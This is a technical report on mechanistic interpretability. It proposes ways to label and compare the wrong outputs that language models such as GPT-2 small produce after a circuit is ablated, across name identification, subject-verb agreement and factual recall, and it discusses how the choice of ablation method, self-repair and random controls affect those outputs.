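# Labelling and comparing what language models output after a circuit is ablated

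## Circuits, ablation and the three test tasks

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out which parts of the network produce a given prediction. One of their standard tests is ablation, in which they replace the output of some part of the network with a value that carries no information about the task, run the model again and look at what changed. Most studies then report how far performance on the task fell. But the model still outputs something after the ablation, and its wrong outputs can be of very different kinds.

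For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the natural next word is "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced how GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, arrives at that name, and found 26 components that are mostly responsible for this prediction. If a researcher switches off the components that find "Mary", the model could output the other name in the prompt ("John"), a word that often follows "to" (such as "the"), or a word with no visible relation to the prompt.

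### How a transformer produces a prediction

GPT-2 small is a transformer, like nearly all current language models. A transformer splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers). Each position in the prompt has a running vector called the residual stream, which is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own.

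Two kinds of component add to the stream. An attention head moves information between positions: in the account of *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024), it reads from the current and earlier positions, weights them, gathers information from those with high weight and writes the result at the current position. An MLP block (short for multi-layer perceptron) reads only the position it writes to, a contrast that *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) puts into a formula. In simplified notation, one layer changes the vector x at a given position in two steps:

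x′ = x + Σₕ headₕ(x, earlier positions)

x″ = x′ + MLP(x′)

GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, so 144 in all. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

p(y | x) = exp(logit of y) / Σₖ exp(logit of k)

Here x stands for the whole prompt, and k runs over the vocabulary, so a gap of d between two logits makes one token eᵈ times as probable as the other. Over 100,000 prompts of the Mary-and-John type, Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 between the right name and the wrong one. On a single prompt, that gap would make "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The right name had the higher logit on 99.3% of prompts, but its average probability was only 49%. Most of the remaining probability almost certainly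 went to tokens that are neither name. A model can give "Mary" a much higher probability than "John" and still rank some third token above both.

Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers. It cannot move information between positions, so the best it can do is predict from word-pair frequencies. Every transformer contains this direct path from the current token to the output, which can supply, in their example, "Obama" after "Barack". Ablating heads leaves the path in place, so one would expect a heavily ablated model to drift towards tokens that commonly follow the last word of the prompt. This expectation is based on the architecture, though, and other paths that survive an ablation may well outweigh the direct path.

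### What a circuit is

A circuit is a small set of model components, and the connections between them, responsible for a behaviour. According to *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025), a circuit is usually no more than 5% of the model.

The name circuit in GPT-2 small consists entirely of attention heads, and Wang and colleagues describe its main mechanism in three steps. Duplicate Token Heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. S-Inhibition Heads move this information to the end of the prompt, where it reduces later heads' attention to "John". Name Mover Heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

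Because these heads do different jobs, there is reason to expect wrong answers to follow a pattern. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick's *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reproduces the circuit in the larger GPT-2 medium and describes mover heads as making the model predict whatever they attend to. If a researcher ablates only the inhibition step, the movers keep copying, but nothing steers them away from "John". Wang and colleagues found partial evidence of this. When they replaced the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads with one from a prompt containing three unrelated names, the movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". Ablating the movers themselves should have a different effect, because it removes the copying step.

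In practice it is not gone. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, took over the copying. Researchers call this self-repair. The answer to the opening question, if only the movers are ablated, is that on average the model still favours "Mary" over "John" by nearly the old margin. A logit difference compares only two tokens, so the result doesn't show how often "Mary" remained the top token in the whole vocabulary.

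### Ablation and the post-ablation prediction

Researchers test whether a circuit is sufficient for a task by ablating everything else in the model, and whether it is necessary by ablating the circuit itself. This report uses "fallback behaviour" only for the second case. Ablation can replace a component's output with zero, an average over many prompts, or its output on a different prompt, and the choice affects what the model outputs. Hanna and colleagues warn that using zero in particular can push a network into states that never occur in normal use, so a drop in performance does not necessarily mean the component mattered for the task.

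Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, give a formula for the output of an ablated model. With the replacement value left general, it reads:

ŷ_S(x) = argmax_y p(y | x; do(S ← a))

S is the set of ablated components, and do(S ← a) means that the researcher forces their outputs to the value a while the rest of the network runs as usual. Li and Subramani set a to zero and call the result the "zero-ablated prediction". The general term here is post-ablation prediction: the token with the highest probability once the chosen components are ablated. Accuracy under ablation is the share of n test prompts on which that token equals the correct answer y:

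acc(S) = (1/n) Σ 1[ŷ_S(x) = y]

The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for anything else.

Many studies use a forced choice in its place. They list a few candidate tokens K(x) for each prompt and take the highest-scoring candidate, ignoring the rest of the vocabulary:

ŷ_K(x) = argmax over k in K(x) of the logit of k

A model's post-ablation prediction can differ from its forced choice between two names. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an ablated model gives "the" a probability of 0.30, "John" 0.08 and "Mary" 0.05. Its post-ablation prediction is "the", but a forced choice between the names returns "John". A reader who saw only the forced choice might conclude that the model had copied the nearest name.

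Removing any large part of a network should also lower accuracy somewhat, so Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a matched random control, which has the same number of heads and MLP blocks but is drawn from outside the circuit. For most of their six tasks, ablating the circuit did more harm than ablating the control. But the harm was barely specific to the task. With circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating the circuits of other tasks (5.4 points with a second circuit-finding method). A large drop can therefore come from losing components that many tasks share.

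### The three tasks

Hanna and colleagues studied versions of all three tasks in the same five models, each with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the standard form of each task in this report and the measure they used.

| Task | Prompt | Correct next token | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name identification | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | Logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
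| Subject-verb agreement | The keys to the cabinet | are, or another plural verb | Probability of plural verbs minus probability of singular verbs |
| Factual recall | The capital of France is | Paris | Logit of "Paris" minus logit of another capital, such as "Rome" |

Name identification is called indirect object identification in the literature. IO is the indirect object, the name that appears once in the prompt ("Mary"). S is the subject, the repeated name ("John"), and S1 and S2 are its first and second mentions. Both possible answers appear in the prompt, and the model has to choose between them. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates and used both orders of the two names in the opening clause, because otherwise a model that always output the first name would appear to solve the task.

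In the agreement task, the verb has to match its subject in number, even when other nouns come between them. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, define an attractor as an intervening noun whose number is the opposite of the subject's. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) uses the sentence "The keys to the cabinet are on the table", in which "cabinet" is singular and close to the verb. The model has to output a verb form that appears nowhere in the prompt, and several forms are right ("are", "were", "have"). Older recurrent networks made many errors on this task, and the one that Giulianelli and colleagues tested preferred the correct verb in 78.1% of natural long-distance sentences. Transformers do far better. *Language Models as Models of Language* cites near-perfect results for BERT, an early transformer, even with several attractors in the sentence.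 This high accuracy is useful because it means that the ablation causes most of the errors that appear after it.

In the recall task, unlike the other two, the prompt contains neither the answer nor a list of options. The model has to get from "France" to "Paris" using knowledge stored in its weights. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) reports two attention heads that carry the country name to the final position, one of which can also map countries to capitals by itself. Ablating heads of this kind may remove the information about which country the question concerns but leave the information from the words "capital of". The model might well then output another well-known capital.

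### Four kinds of output, and why accuracy cannot separate them

Nearest-token copying means outputting, or agreeing with, the closest earlier token of the right kind. The model would output "John" in the first prompt, "is" to agree with "cabinet" in the second, and perhaps "France" in the third. A frequency default is the most common output overall, after the preceding words, or for that type of question. Positional choice means picking an item only by its place in the prompt, such as first or last. Degradation is output that fits no such heuristic and shows general damage to the model.

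The first three count as fallbacks only if they occur more often than expected by chance and more often than after control ablations. They can also produce the same output on a single prompt. In the prompt about the drink, "John" is both the nearest name and the last one, so that output alone cannot show which heuristic applies.

Accuracy treats every wrong token the same, so it doesn't show which abilities a model lost when it was ablated. Suppose two ablated models each get 40 of 100 name prompts right (these figures are also invented). On the other 60, the first model outputs the repeated name 55 times, while the second outputs 60 unrelated tokens, including commas and word fragments. Both score 40%, but the second has lost much more than the first, which can still find a name and copy it but can no longer rule out the repeated one.

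An average logit difference is also ambiguous. A value near zero can mean that the two names have about the same logit on every prompt, or that the right name has a much higher logit on half of the prompts and the wrong name has a much higher logit on the other half.

Accuracy does occasionally hint at the kind of error. In *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016), Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg found worse-than-chance performance on some sentences with attractors. Random guessing between two verb forms gives about 50%, so they concluded that the attractors were misleading the networks rather than just making them guess. This inference works only when accuracy is below chance. If half the subjects in the test set are singular, a model that always outputs the singular form scores 50%, the same as random guessing.

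Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) show in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* that real circuits can score well overall while failing to reproduce most of the full model's errors. They ablated everything outside the name circuit in GPT-2 small and checked, prompt by prompt, whether the circuit made the same forced choice between the two names as the full model. Across four versions of the circuit, the choices matched on 97.3% to 99.5% of the prompts that the full model got right, but on only 11.4% to 41.7% of those it got wrong. The full model made only 884 errors in 100,000 prompts, so these mismatches barely lower overall agreement. For Wang and colleagues' published circuit, overall agreement works out at roughly 98.8%, even though the circuit reproduced just 15.2% of the errors.

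This experiment keeps the circuit and removes the rest of the model, so its percentages are not fallback rates, but the same scoring also works when the circuit is ablated. For prompts the full model got wrong, Zhang and colleagues recommend distinguishing three outcomes: the circuit gives the same wrong answer, a different wrong answer or the correct one. With only two candidate names, the circuit cannot give a different wrong answer, because there is only one wrong name. A forced choice between "Mary" and "John" has the same limit after an ablation, since it produces one of the two names even when the model's output is pure noise.

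## How the method of ablation affects what the model outputs

Later layers process the value that replaces an ablated head's output as they would the real output, so that value can influence which wrong word the model produces. If an ablated model completes the prompt about Mary and John with "Anna", the name may have come from the inserted value rather than from the model's default behavior.

### Four replacement values

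*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into two parts. In simplified notation:

headₕ(x) = μₕ + δₕ(x)

Here μₕ is the head's average output over a reference set of prompts, and δₕ(x) is what the current prompt adds. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only δₕ(x). Resample ablation inserts the head's output on a different prompt, the donor, so it replaces δₕ(x) with δₕ(donor). Optimal ablation inserts a constant chosen to keep the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's.

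| Method | Value inserted | Information that survives | Outputs it makes likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | None | Words unrelated to the task, or noise |
| Mean | Average over reference prompts | Whatever the reference prompts share | Wrong answers of the right type, such as names |
| Resample | Output on one donor prompt | Whatever the two prompts share, plus the donor's own details | The donor's answer |
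| Optimal | A fitted constant | Nothing about the current prompt, but possibly what is typical of the test set | The original answer, or a common one |

The last column is an expectation from the design of each method, not a set of measured rates.

Zero sounds neutral but often isn't. Wang and colleagues found that it gave noisy results in GPT-2 small, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. Zero can also coincide with a value that means something. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judge whether a statement is true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the effect. They place any replacement value for such a neuron on a single scale, the dose λ:

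a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

Each statement x has a partner x′ with the opposite truth value. The neuron's activations on the two are a(x) and a(x′), their midpoint is m, and their difference is Δ = a(x′) − a(x). On x, the neuron keeps its normal activation a(x) at λ = 1, is set to m at λ = 0, and is set to a(x′) at λ = −1.

Suppose the neuron's activation is 4 on true statements and 0 on false ones. Setting it to zero lowers the activation by 4 on every true statement, a dose of −1, and has no effect on false ones. The ablated model would lean towards "false" on both kinds of statement, and a researcher could easily record this as a default answer.

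The result of mean ablation depends on which prompts are averaged. Wang and colleagues built a reference set from their own templates, but replaced the two names in the original prompts with three unrelated ones, so that no name occurs twice and no answer is clearly right. They averaged within each template, which keeps the grammatical role of each position the same. The average still indicates that a name comes next, but not which one. They didn't average over the original prompts because those always repeat a name, and the average would have preserved that information.

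A high rate of name-like answers after this kind of ablation is therefore partly a result of the method. Replacing activations with an average over ordinary web text should remove the clue that a name comes next, much as replacing them with zero does. The three-name average makes sense for studying how the model chooses between names, but not for testing whether it still outputs names at all.

The same reasoning applies to the other two tasks. An average over many "The capital of ... is" prompts still indicates that a capital comes next, so the model tends to output well-known capitals, which a labeller would count as frequency defaults. In the agreement task, a reference set with mostly singular subjects biases the average towards the singular. Including equal numbers of singular and plural subjects avoids this.

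Resampling can make the model output a specific wrong answer taken from the donor prompt. If the donor prompt is about Paul and Anna and its answer is "Anna", the inserted values may cause the model to output "Anna" for a prompt that never mentions her. A labeller who sees only the prompt and the output might conclude that the model defaulted to a common name. The mistake is harder to spot in the agreement task, because values from a donor prompt with a singular subject can make the model output "is" after "The keys to the cabinet", as if it had agreed with "cabinet".

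In one test, Pythia 2.8B, an open model, had to choose which of three sports an athlete plays. Mean ablation left it with 33% accuracy, which is chance, whereas resample ablation left it with 0%, because each donor pushed it towards one particular other sport. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast for the neurons in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct that matter most for language tasks. Replacing their values with the average lowered accuracy by 6.2 points, compared with 19.6 points when the values came from counterfactual prompts, where the right answer is different. The paper calls these counterfactual values "actively misleading".

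A researcher can easily check whether the donor affects the output by storing the donor's answer with every resampled prediction, counting how often the two match, and running each prompt with several donors. If the output changes with the donor, it should not count as a fallback.

### Missing information and misleading information

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways a replacement value can do damage: deletion, which removes information about the prompt, and spoofing, which inserts false information. Spoofing can make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or give the model conflicting signals that did not occur in training.

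Their optimal ablation keeps spoofing as low as a constant can. It inserts

a* = argmin_a E[ L( M(x; a), M(x) ) ]

where M(x) is the intact model's prediction, M(x; a) is its prediction with the component fixed at a, and L measures how far apart the two are. No formula gives a* directly, so they start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. A constant tells the model nothing about the individual prompt. So if a zero, a mean or a randomly drawn donor value does more damage than a*, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

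On the name task in GPT-2 small, most of the damage came from the value inserted by the ablation rather than from the removal of the component. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. Even under mean ablation, the least damaging of these three, the inserted value caused about two thirds of the measured loss.

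This is a serious warning for anyone who labels wrong outputs, although Li and Janson measured shifts in the whole probability distribution and did not record which wrong tokens appeared. Optimal ablation also has a drawback here. Researchers fit the constant on the task, so it can reflect whatever is common in the test set. If "London" were the answer to a fifth of the recall prompts, the best constant might well push the model towards "London" on every prompt, and the ablated model would then show a frequency default that the fitting had produced. Fitting the constant on prompts whose answers differ from those in the test would reduce this risk.

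### How far one score can move

The best-known number for the name circuit is also sensitive to these choices. Wang and colleagues kept their 26 heads, ablated all the others with three-name averages, and found that the circuit retained 87% of the full model's logit difference. They call this property faithfulness. Measuring it tests whether the circuit is sufficient, but relies on the same operations as a fallback study.

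The published circuit specifies both heads and the connections between them. Ablating the heads outside the circuit leaves every connection among the remaining heads intact, including connections that the circuit doesn't contain. Ablating the connections (edges) outside the circuit instead of the heads (nodes) raises the average score to nearly 150%, which means the isolated circuit separates the two names more strongly than the whole model does. Scores also vary widely across individual prompts. Some exceed 10,000%, and few are close to 100%.

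The score also rises with the number of prompts in the mean, and a mean over only about four is enough to reproduce the 87%. The score is probably lower with fewer prompts because their mean still contains information about particular names, which makes the model more likely to output those names. Resampling is equivalent to using the mean of a single prompt, so it should do worse.

Li and Janson's results agree with this. They searched for the best name circuits with 1,000 connections under each ablation method. The loss under optimal ablation was 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling, so the loss under resampling was roughly three times the loss under mean ablation. A fallback rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the replacement value, which reference prompts the researcher used and how many, and whether they ablated nodes or edges.

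### Self-repair

Even a well-chosen replacement value doesn't guarantee that ablation removes the function. In GPT-2 small, self-repair limited the loss from ablating the Name Movers to 5%. Of the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues identified, four closely resembled the original Name Movers, while others copied both names or mainly the repeated one.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the handover in the same model. The gap between the right and wrong names fell about 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29, after they ablated the three Name Movers. (Their intact gap was smaller than the 3.56 Wang and colleagues found, so the two percentages are not strictly comparable.) The backups' direct contribution to the gap rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues ablated the movers and the backups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the damage from ablating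 each head alone. Ablating heads one at a time would therefore understate how much the model depends on this group.

They also tested whether the backups compensate for the ablated movers. They ablated the movers again but froze the backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that the backups could not respond to the ablation. The gap shrank by a further 0.57. That would still leave it at around 1.7, so the backups explain only part of the remaining preference for the right name.

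Self-repair makes outputs after ablation harder to label. The model may answer correctly because other heads took over, even if the ablated heads normally matter. Any errors come from a model in which the backup heads are active, including the few that tend to copy "John". To find out what the model outputs without the copying step, a researcher can ablate the movers and the backups together, or freeze the backups, and compare the outputs with those from ablating the movers alone.

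### Matched random controls

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) illustrates why matched random controls are needed and how they can go wrong. Xu tested three models with about a billion active parameters each (Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B) on four tasks: identifying names, picking a year later than a given one, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which person lives in which city. For each task, Xu screened for heads with a particular attention pattern, mean-ablated the top few, and compared the result with ablating the same number of random heads from the same layers.

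On the sequence task, ablating five screened heads in OLMo 1B cut accuracy from 80.5% to zero. This is not decisive evidence that the model depends on those particular heads for the task, because ablating five random heads from the same layer cut accuracy by 40.7 percentage points. When Xu repeated the random draw ten times, the average drop was 57.5 points, with a standard deviation of 18.1. All five screened heads were in the first layer, where the model does its basic processing of the input, and removing almost any five heads there is destructive. Anyone labelling this ablated model's wrong outputs would therefore probably find that a good part of them reflect degradation.

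A single random draw can also overstate a circuit's effect. On the name task in OLMo 1B, ablating the top five S-Inhibition heads lowered accuracy by 32 points, while ablating the first random set raised it by 5. Over ten draws, ablating random sets lowered accuracy by 6.6 points on average. Ablating the S-Inhibition heads still did much more harm, but the gap was smaller than the first draw suggested.

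Xu's comparisons between screened and random heads within one model are safer to use than the absolute scores. Xu reports that GPT-2 small ranks the right name above the wrong one on only 57% of prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues found 99.3%. Different prompts could account for some of this gap, but it is very large and Xu doesn't explain it.

Ablating random connections as a control can damage a model too little as well as too much. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studied circuits that make a model continue a sentence with a person rather than a thing. In four models, ablating random connections had no effect comparable to ablating the circuit. This shows that the circuit matters, but it gives researchers few wrong outputs to use for comparison, because a model that has lost only unimportant connections makes few new errors.

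As a stricter control, Gong and colleagues drew 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real Name Movers in depth, damage to the task and size of the change in the model's output. Ablating these sets did not reveal the backup heads the way ablating the real Name Movers did. They ranked the heads in each case, and the ranking separated the backups from other heads with a score of 0.94 when they ablated the real Name Movers but 0.40 when they ablated the matched sets, where 0.5 is chance.

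A fallback study could borrow this design. If ablating the name circuit and ablating a control set both produce about 40 errors per 100 prompts, but the repeated name accounts for 35 errors in the first case and 10 in the second, the difference is not just a matter of how badly the model is damaged. (These figures are invented.)

### Unmasked heuristic or artefact

Even if a fallback appears more often after the circuit is ablated than under a good control, it has two possible explanations. The heuristic may already have been active in the intact model, where the circuit normally outweighed it, so that ablation only reveals it. Or the fallback may be an artefact, produced because the replacement value puts the network into a state that never arises in normal use.

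When Xu ablated the name-mover and S-Inhibition heads together in Pythia 1B, the average logit difference went from +4.00 to −0.47, so on average the repeated name scored slightly higher than the correct one. Perhaps other parts of the model always favour a name that occurs twice, and these heads normally counteract them. Or the averaged outputs of the ablated heads may happen to favour the repeated name. The logit difference alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

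There is decent evidence that unmasking happens. In Pythia 1B's version of the city task, ablating five heads raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%, while ablating random heads lowered it by 7.6 points. General damage is unlikely to explain such a large improvement. The more natural explanation is that the rest of the model already supported the right city and the five heads were interfering, as Xu concludes.

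Ahmad and colleagues make the same kind of argument about self-repair. They tested 81 downstream units, mostly single neurons or similar directions in the model's weights, and 68 changed their contribution in proportion to the dose. Of those 68, 52 were what they call counterweights, which push against the main signal in the intact model and push less as that signal weakens. At low enough doses, some end up supporting the original answer. In GPT-2 small's name circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven were counterweights. On this account, opposition already present in the intact model weakens when the main signal is removed, and nothing new switches on after the ablation.

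This fits the finding that the backup heads already contributed 0.57 before anyone ablated the movers. But it is evidence about how the right answer survives, and doesn't establish that wrong answers also come from standing heuristics. Ahmad and colleagues also chose units linked to words about truth and falsity, so the proportions may not hold for the rest of the model.

The best evidence for the view that the output is an artefact of the ablation method is Li and Janson's finding that spoofing accounts for most of the loss under zero, mean and resample ablation. Replacing part of a model's activity can also change its behaviour by activating a dormant pathway, as Makelov and colleagues found in work cited by *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of a vision model.

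Both readings are probably right some of the time, and a single ablation can involve both. Three tests help determine which one explains a particular fallback in a particular experiment, though none of the studies above has applied all three to labelled wrong outputs.

#### Agreement across ablation methods

A heuristic that the model had before ablation should appear whichever replacement value the researcher uses. If the model outputs the repeated name under zero ablation but not under mean or optimal ablation, the zero value is a more likely cause than an existing heuristic.

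Similar results from two ablation methods are informative only when the methods insert clearly different values. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compares zero and mean ablation of units that matter for grammatical agreement. In five of the models, the accuracy drops from the two methods were almost perfectly correlated (0.988 to 0.999). The average activations in those models were close to zero, so the two methods inserted nearly the same values. In GPT-2, where the averages often differ from zero, the correlation was only 0.541.

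Two ablation methods can give similar accuracy but different outputs. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions about which circuits matter, but a labelling study has to compare the wrong tokens prompt by prompt. The comparison should also account for what each method preserves. A three-name average favours names by design, so if the model outputs names more often than it does under zero ablation, that isn't evidence against a fallback. It is more useful to compare which name the model outputs when it outputs one.

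#### Increasing doses

Instead of replacing a component's output all at once, a researcher can mix it gradually with the replacement value r:

a_t = (1 − t)·a(x) + t·r

At t = 0 the component is intact, and at t = 1 the ablation is complete. At each step, the researcher records the logits of the right answer and the fallback token rather than only the top token, which switches suddenly even when the logits change smoothly. Suppose the logit of "Mary" falls steadily from 15 to 11 while "John" stays at 12 (invented values again). The top token then switches from "Mary" to "John" at t = 0.75.

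In this example "John" was a strong candidate from the start and became the highest-scoring token once "Mary" dropped, as the unmasking reading predicts. An artefact would be more likely if "John" had started far down the ranking and climbed only for one choice of r, or only after the component left its normal range. Ahmad and colleagues found that straight lines fitted to three doses predicted the effects at intermediate doses fairly well (R² between 0.65 and 0.91 across the four models), but only within the natural range. Past a dose of −1, the response levelled off. Gong and colleagues also saw a graded response, with the backups contributing more as more Name Movers were removed, while random heads stayed flat.

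A misleading signal can also grow smoothly as more of it enters the network, so a smooth curve does not prove unmasking. The supposed fallback token's rank in the intact model is more informative and is worth checking before any ablation.

#### Loss on unrelated passages

The last test looks for general damage. The researcher runs the ablated model on ordinary text and measures its average loss per token:

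loss(S) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, ..., wₜ₋₁; do(S ← a))

T is the number of tokens in the passage and wₜ is the token at position t. If this loss is much higher than the intact model's, the ablation has damaged more than the model's ability to do the task. A label such as "frequency default" then becomes doubtful, because a badly damaged model may output "the" after almost anything.

Gong and colleagues measured how much an ablation shifted the model's predictions on unrelated text, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The shift was 0.09 when they removed the Name Movers and the eight documented backups, and 0.24 when they removed the Name Movers and eight random heads. So removing much of the copying machinery can disturb predictions on other text less than removing a random choice of heads.

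Wang and colleagues' averages are specific to positions in a template, which an arbitrary passage doesn't have. The researcher has to use an average over ordinary text instead, so the test covers a slightly different ablation from the one that produced the fallback. A low loss is also weaker evidence than a high one, because resampling on the name task can insert "Anna" into a prompt about Mary and John even when those heads barely matter for ordinary text. This test therefore has to be combined with the check on donors.

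## Rules for labelling a prediction after ablation

Researchers need to label each wrong output before they can ask whether a fallback is an existing heuristic or an artefact, but published ablation results rarely include such labels. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that accuracy after ablation was 0.0% for 69 of 75 circuits in the Pythia models and 0.44% for the other six. Accuracy that low suggests that the circuits are necessary, but it does not show what the models output instead.

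There is no standard procedure for labelling post-ablation outputs across name identification, agreement and factual recall. The steps below are a proposal, with parts borrowed from studies that labelled outputs for narrower purposes.

### The procedure

1. Fix the rules, word lists and thresholds before looking at any output from the ablated model.
2. Run the intact model and keep the prompts on which its top token, out of the whole vocabulary, is an accepted answer.
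3. Ablate the circuit and run the kept prompts again. Store the full probability distribution, or at least the top token, the next ten tokens and the logit of the right answer. If the ablation used a donor prompt, store the donor's answer too.
4. Test the top token against every rule and store every match, even when the output is right.
5. Check every output for signs of general damage.
6. Resolve ties between rules.
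7. Sort the outputs that match no rule into related but wrong, degradation and unresolved.

Step 2 excludes errors that the intact model also made. In *The Readout Shortcut*, Liu (2026) zeroed five attention heads in Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model. The ablated model gave the wrong final answer to 21 of 100 arithmetic problems. The intact model had failed on one of the 100, so one of the 21 failures may not be due to the ablation. The correction is tiny here, but it grows with the intact model's error rate.

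For step 4, each rule r picks out a set of tokens C_r(x) for the prompt x, and the researcher records whether the post-ablation prediction is among them:

m_r(x) = 1[ŷ_S(x) ∈ C_r(x)]

If the researcher stopped at the first match, the results would depend on the order of the rules. Suppose 60 wrong outputs match both "nearest name" and "second name in the opening clause" (an invented figure). Testing the nearest name first gives 60 cases of nearest-token copying and no positional choices, and the reverse order gives the reverse result. Storing every match allows the researcher to report a range instead, where n is the number of kept prompts:

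lowest rate of r = (1/n) Σ m_r(x) · 1[no other rule matches]

highest rate of r = (1/n) Σ m_r(x)

In the example, the count for each rule could be anywhere from 0 to 60, which is all that the data support.

When an output matches more than one label, two labels take priority. "Answer preserved" comes first, because a right answer is not an error. The other matches are still worth keeping. For example, after "The key to the cabinet", the output "is" agrees with both nouns, so it doesn't show that the model can still find the subject. "Donor answer" comes next, because the output may come from the inserted values, and the researcher should rerun the prompt with another donor. For all other ties, the researcher compares the tied rules on prompts where they predict different tokens. If the data include no such prompts, the output keeps a joint label.

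### What each label requires

| Label | Condition on the top token | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer preserved | On the list of accepted answers | "Mary"; "are" or "were"; "Paris" |
| Donor answer | Right for the donor prompt but wrong for this one | "Anna", in a prompt about Mary and John |
| Nearest-token copying | Repeats, or agrees with, the closest earlier token of the right kind | "John"; "is" after "cabinet" |
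| Other copying from the prompt | Fits a different copying rule, such as "the name that occurs twice", or is another word from the prompt | "store"; "capital" |
| Positional choice | The item in one fixed slot, whichever item is there | The first name in the opening clause |
| Frequency default | The top entry on a frequency list made without the ablated model | "the"; "is"; "London" |
| Related but wrong | Right type, but fits no rule above | "Sarah"; "Oslo" |
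| Degradation | Fits no rule, and there is separate evidence of general damage | A comma or a word fragment |
| Unresolved | Anything left over | |

Each label records a match on one prompt and does not by itself establish a fallback.

Positional choice needs the most care. The last name in the prompt is always the one nearest the end, so "last" and "nearest" would label the same rule. A positional rule therefore has to refer to a slot, such as the second name in the opening clause. When the names swap places, the model should output whichever name is now in that slot.

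A labelling rule may need to mention the words around a copied number as well as its position. Liu gave small models a worked solution to an arithmetic problem, with a wrong number added just before the final answer. Qwen2.5-1.5B copied the number 89.3% of the time when it followed "the answer is", 44.8% when it stood alone, and 20.6% when it followed the word "Note". The number was in the same position in all three cases, so "copies the last number" would be a poor description of what the model does.

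The best published example of rules that predict different outputs comes from patching, in which the researcher inserts a vector from another prompt to see what it carries over. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) illustrates this with a prompt in which Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, followed by a question about Tim. The researchers replace the vector at the final position with one from a donor prompt that asks about Ann. In the donor prompt, Ann is second in the list and loves pie. If the vector carries a position, the model should output "jam", the second item in the original list. If it carries the name "Ann", the output should be "ale". If it carries a pointer to the answer itself, the output should be "pie". If the patch has no effect, the output should remain "tea".

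"Pie" is still ambiguous in this design because it is also the donor's answer. It could mean that the model followed a pointer or that the patch inserted a finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed a separate experiment to confirm that the pointer exists. A labelling study that uses donor prompts has the same problem whenever the donor's answer also appears in the original prompt, so it is best to choose donors whose answers do not appear there.

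The same experiments show why unexplained outputs need their own label. When the list had 20 groups, position explained only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's outputs for groups in the middle. Gur-Arieh and colleagues labelled outputs that fitted none of the three explanations "mixed" and checked their positions in the list. Most were close to the position that the positional rule predicted, so they looked more like imprecise applications of that rule than like noise.

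Of Liu's 21 failures, 14 were two or three times the right number, and none was a verbatim copy. A scheme with rules only for copying would have left those 14 unexplained. A researcher who finds a pattern like this can add a rule for it, but should then test the rule on new prompts, because it will fit the outputs it was based on.

### Evidence for degradation

Failing to match a rule is not evidence of damage, since the list of rules may be incomplete. One direct sign of damage is high entropy, which means that the model spreads its probability over many tokens:

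H(x) = −Σₖ p(k | x; do(S ← a)) log p(k | x; do(S ← a))

Entropy should be compared with the intact model's on the same prompts, because it is naturally high when many continuations are reasonable, as after "The keys to the cabinet". A token of the wrong type, such as a comma where a name belongs, is another sign of damage. A third sign is higher loss on ordinary text, which describes the ablation as a whole rather than any one output.

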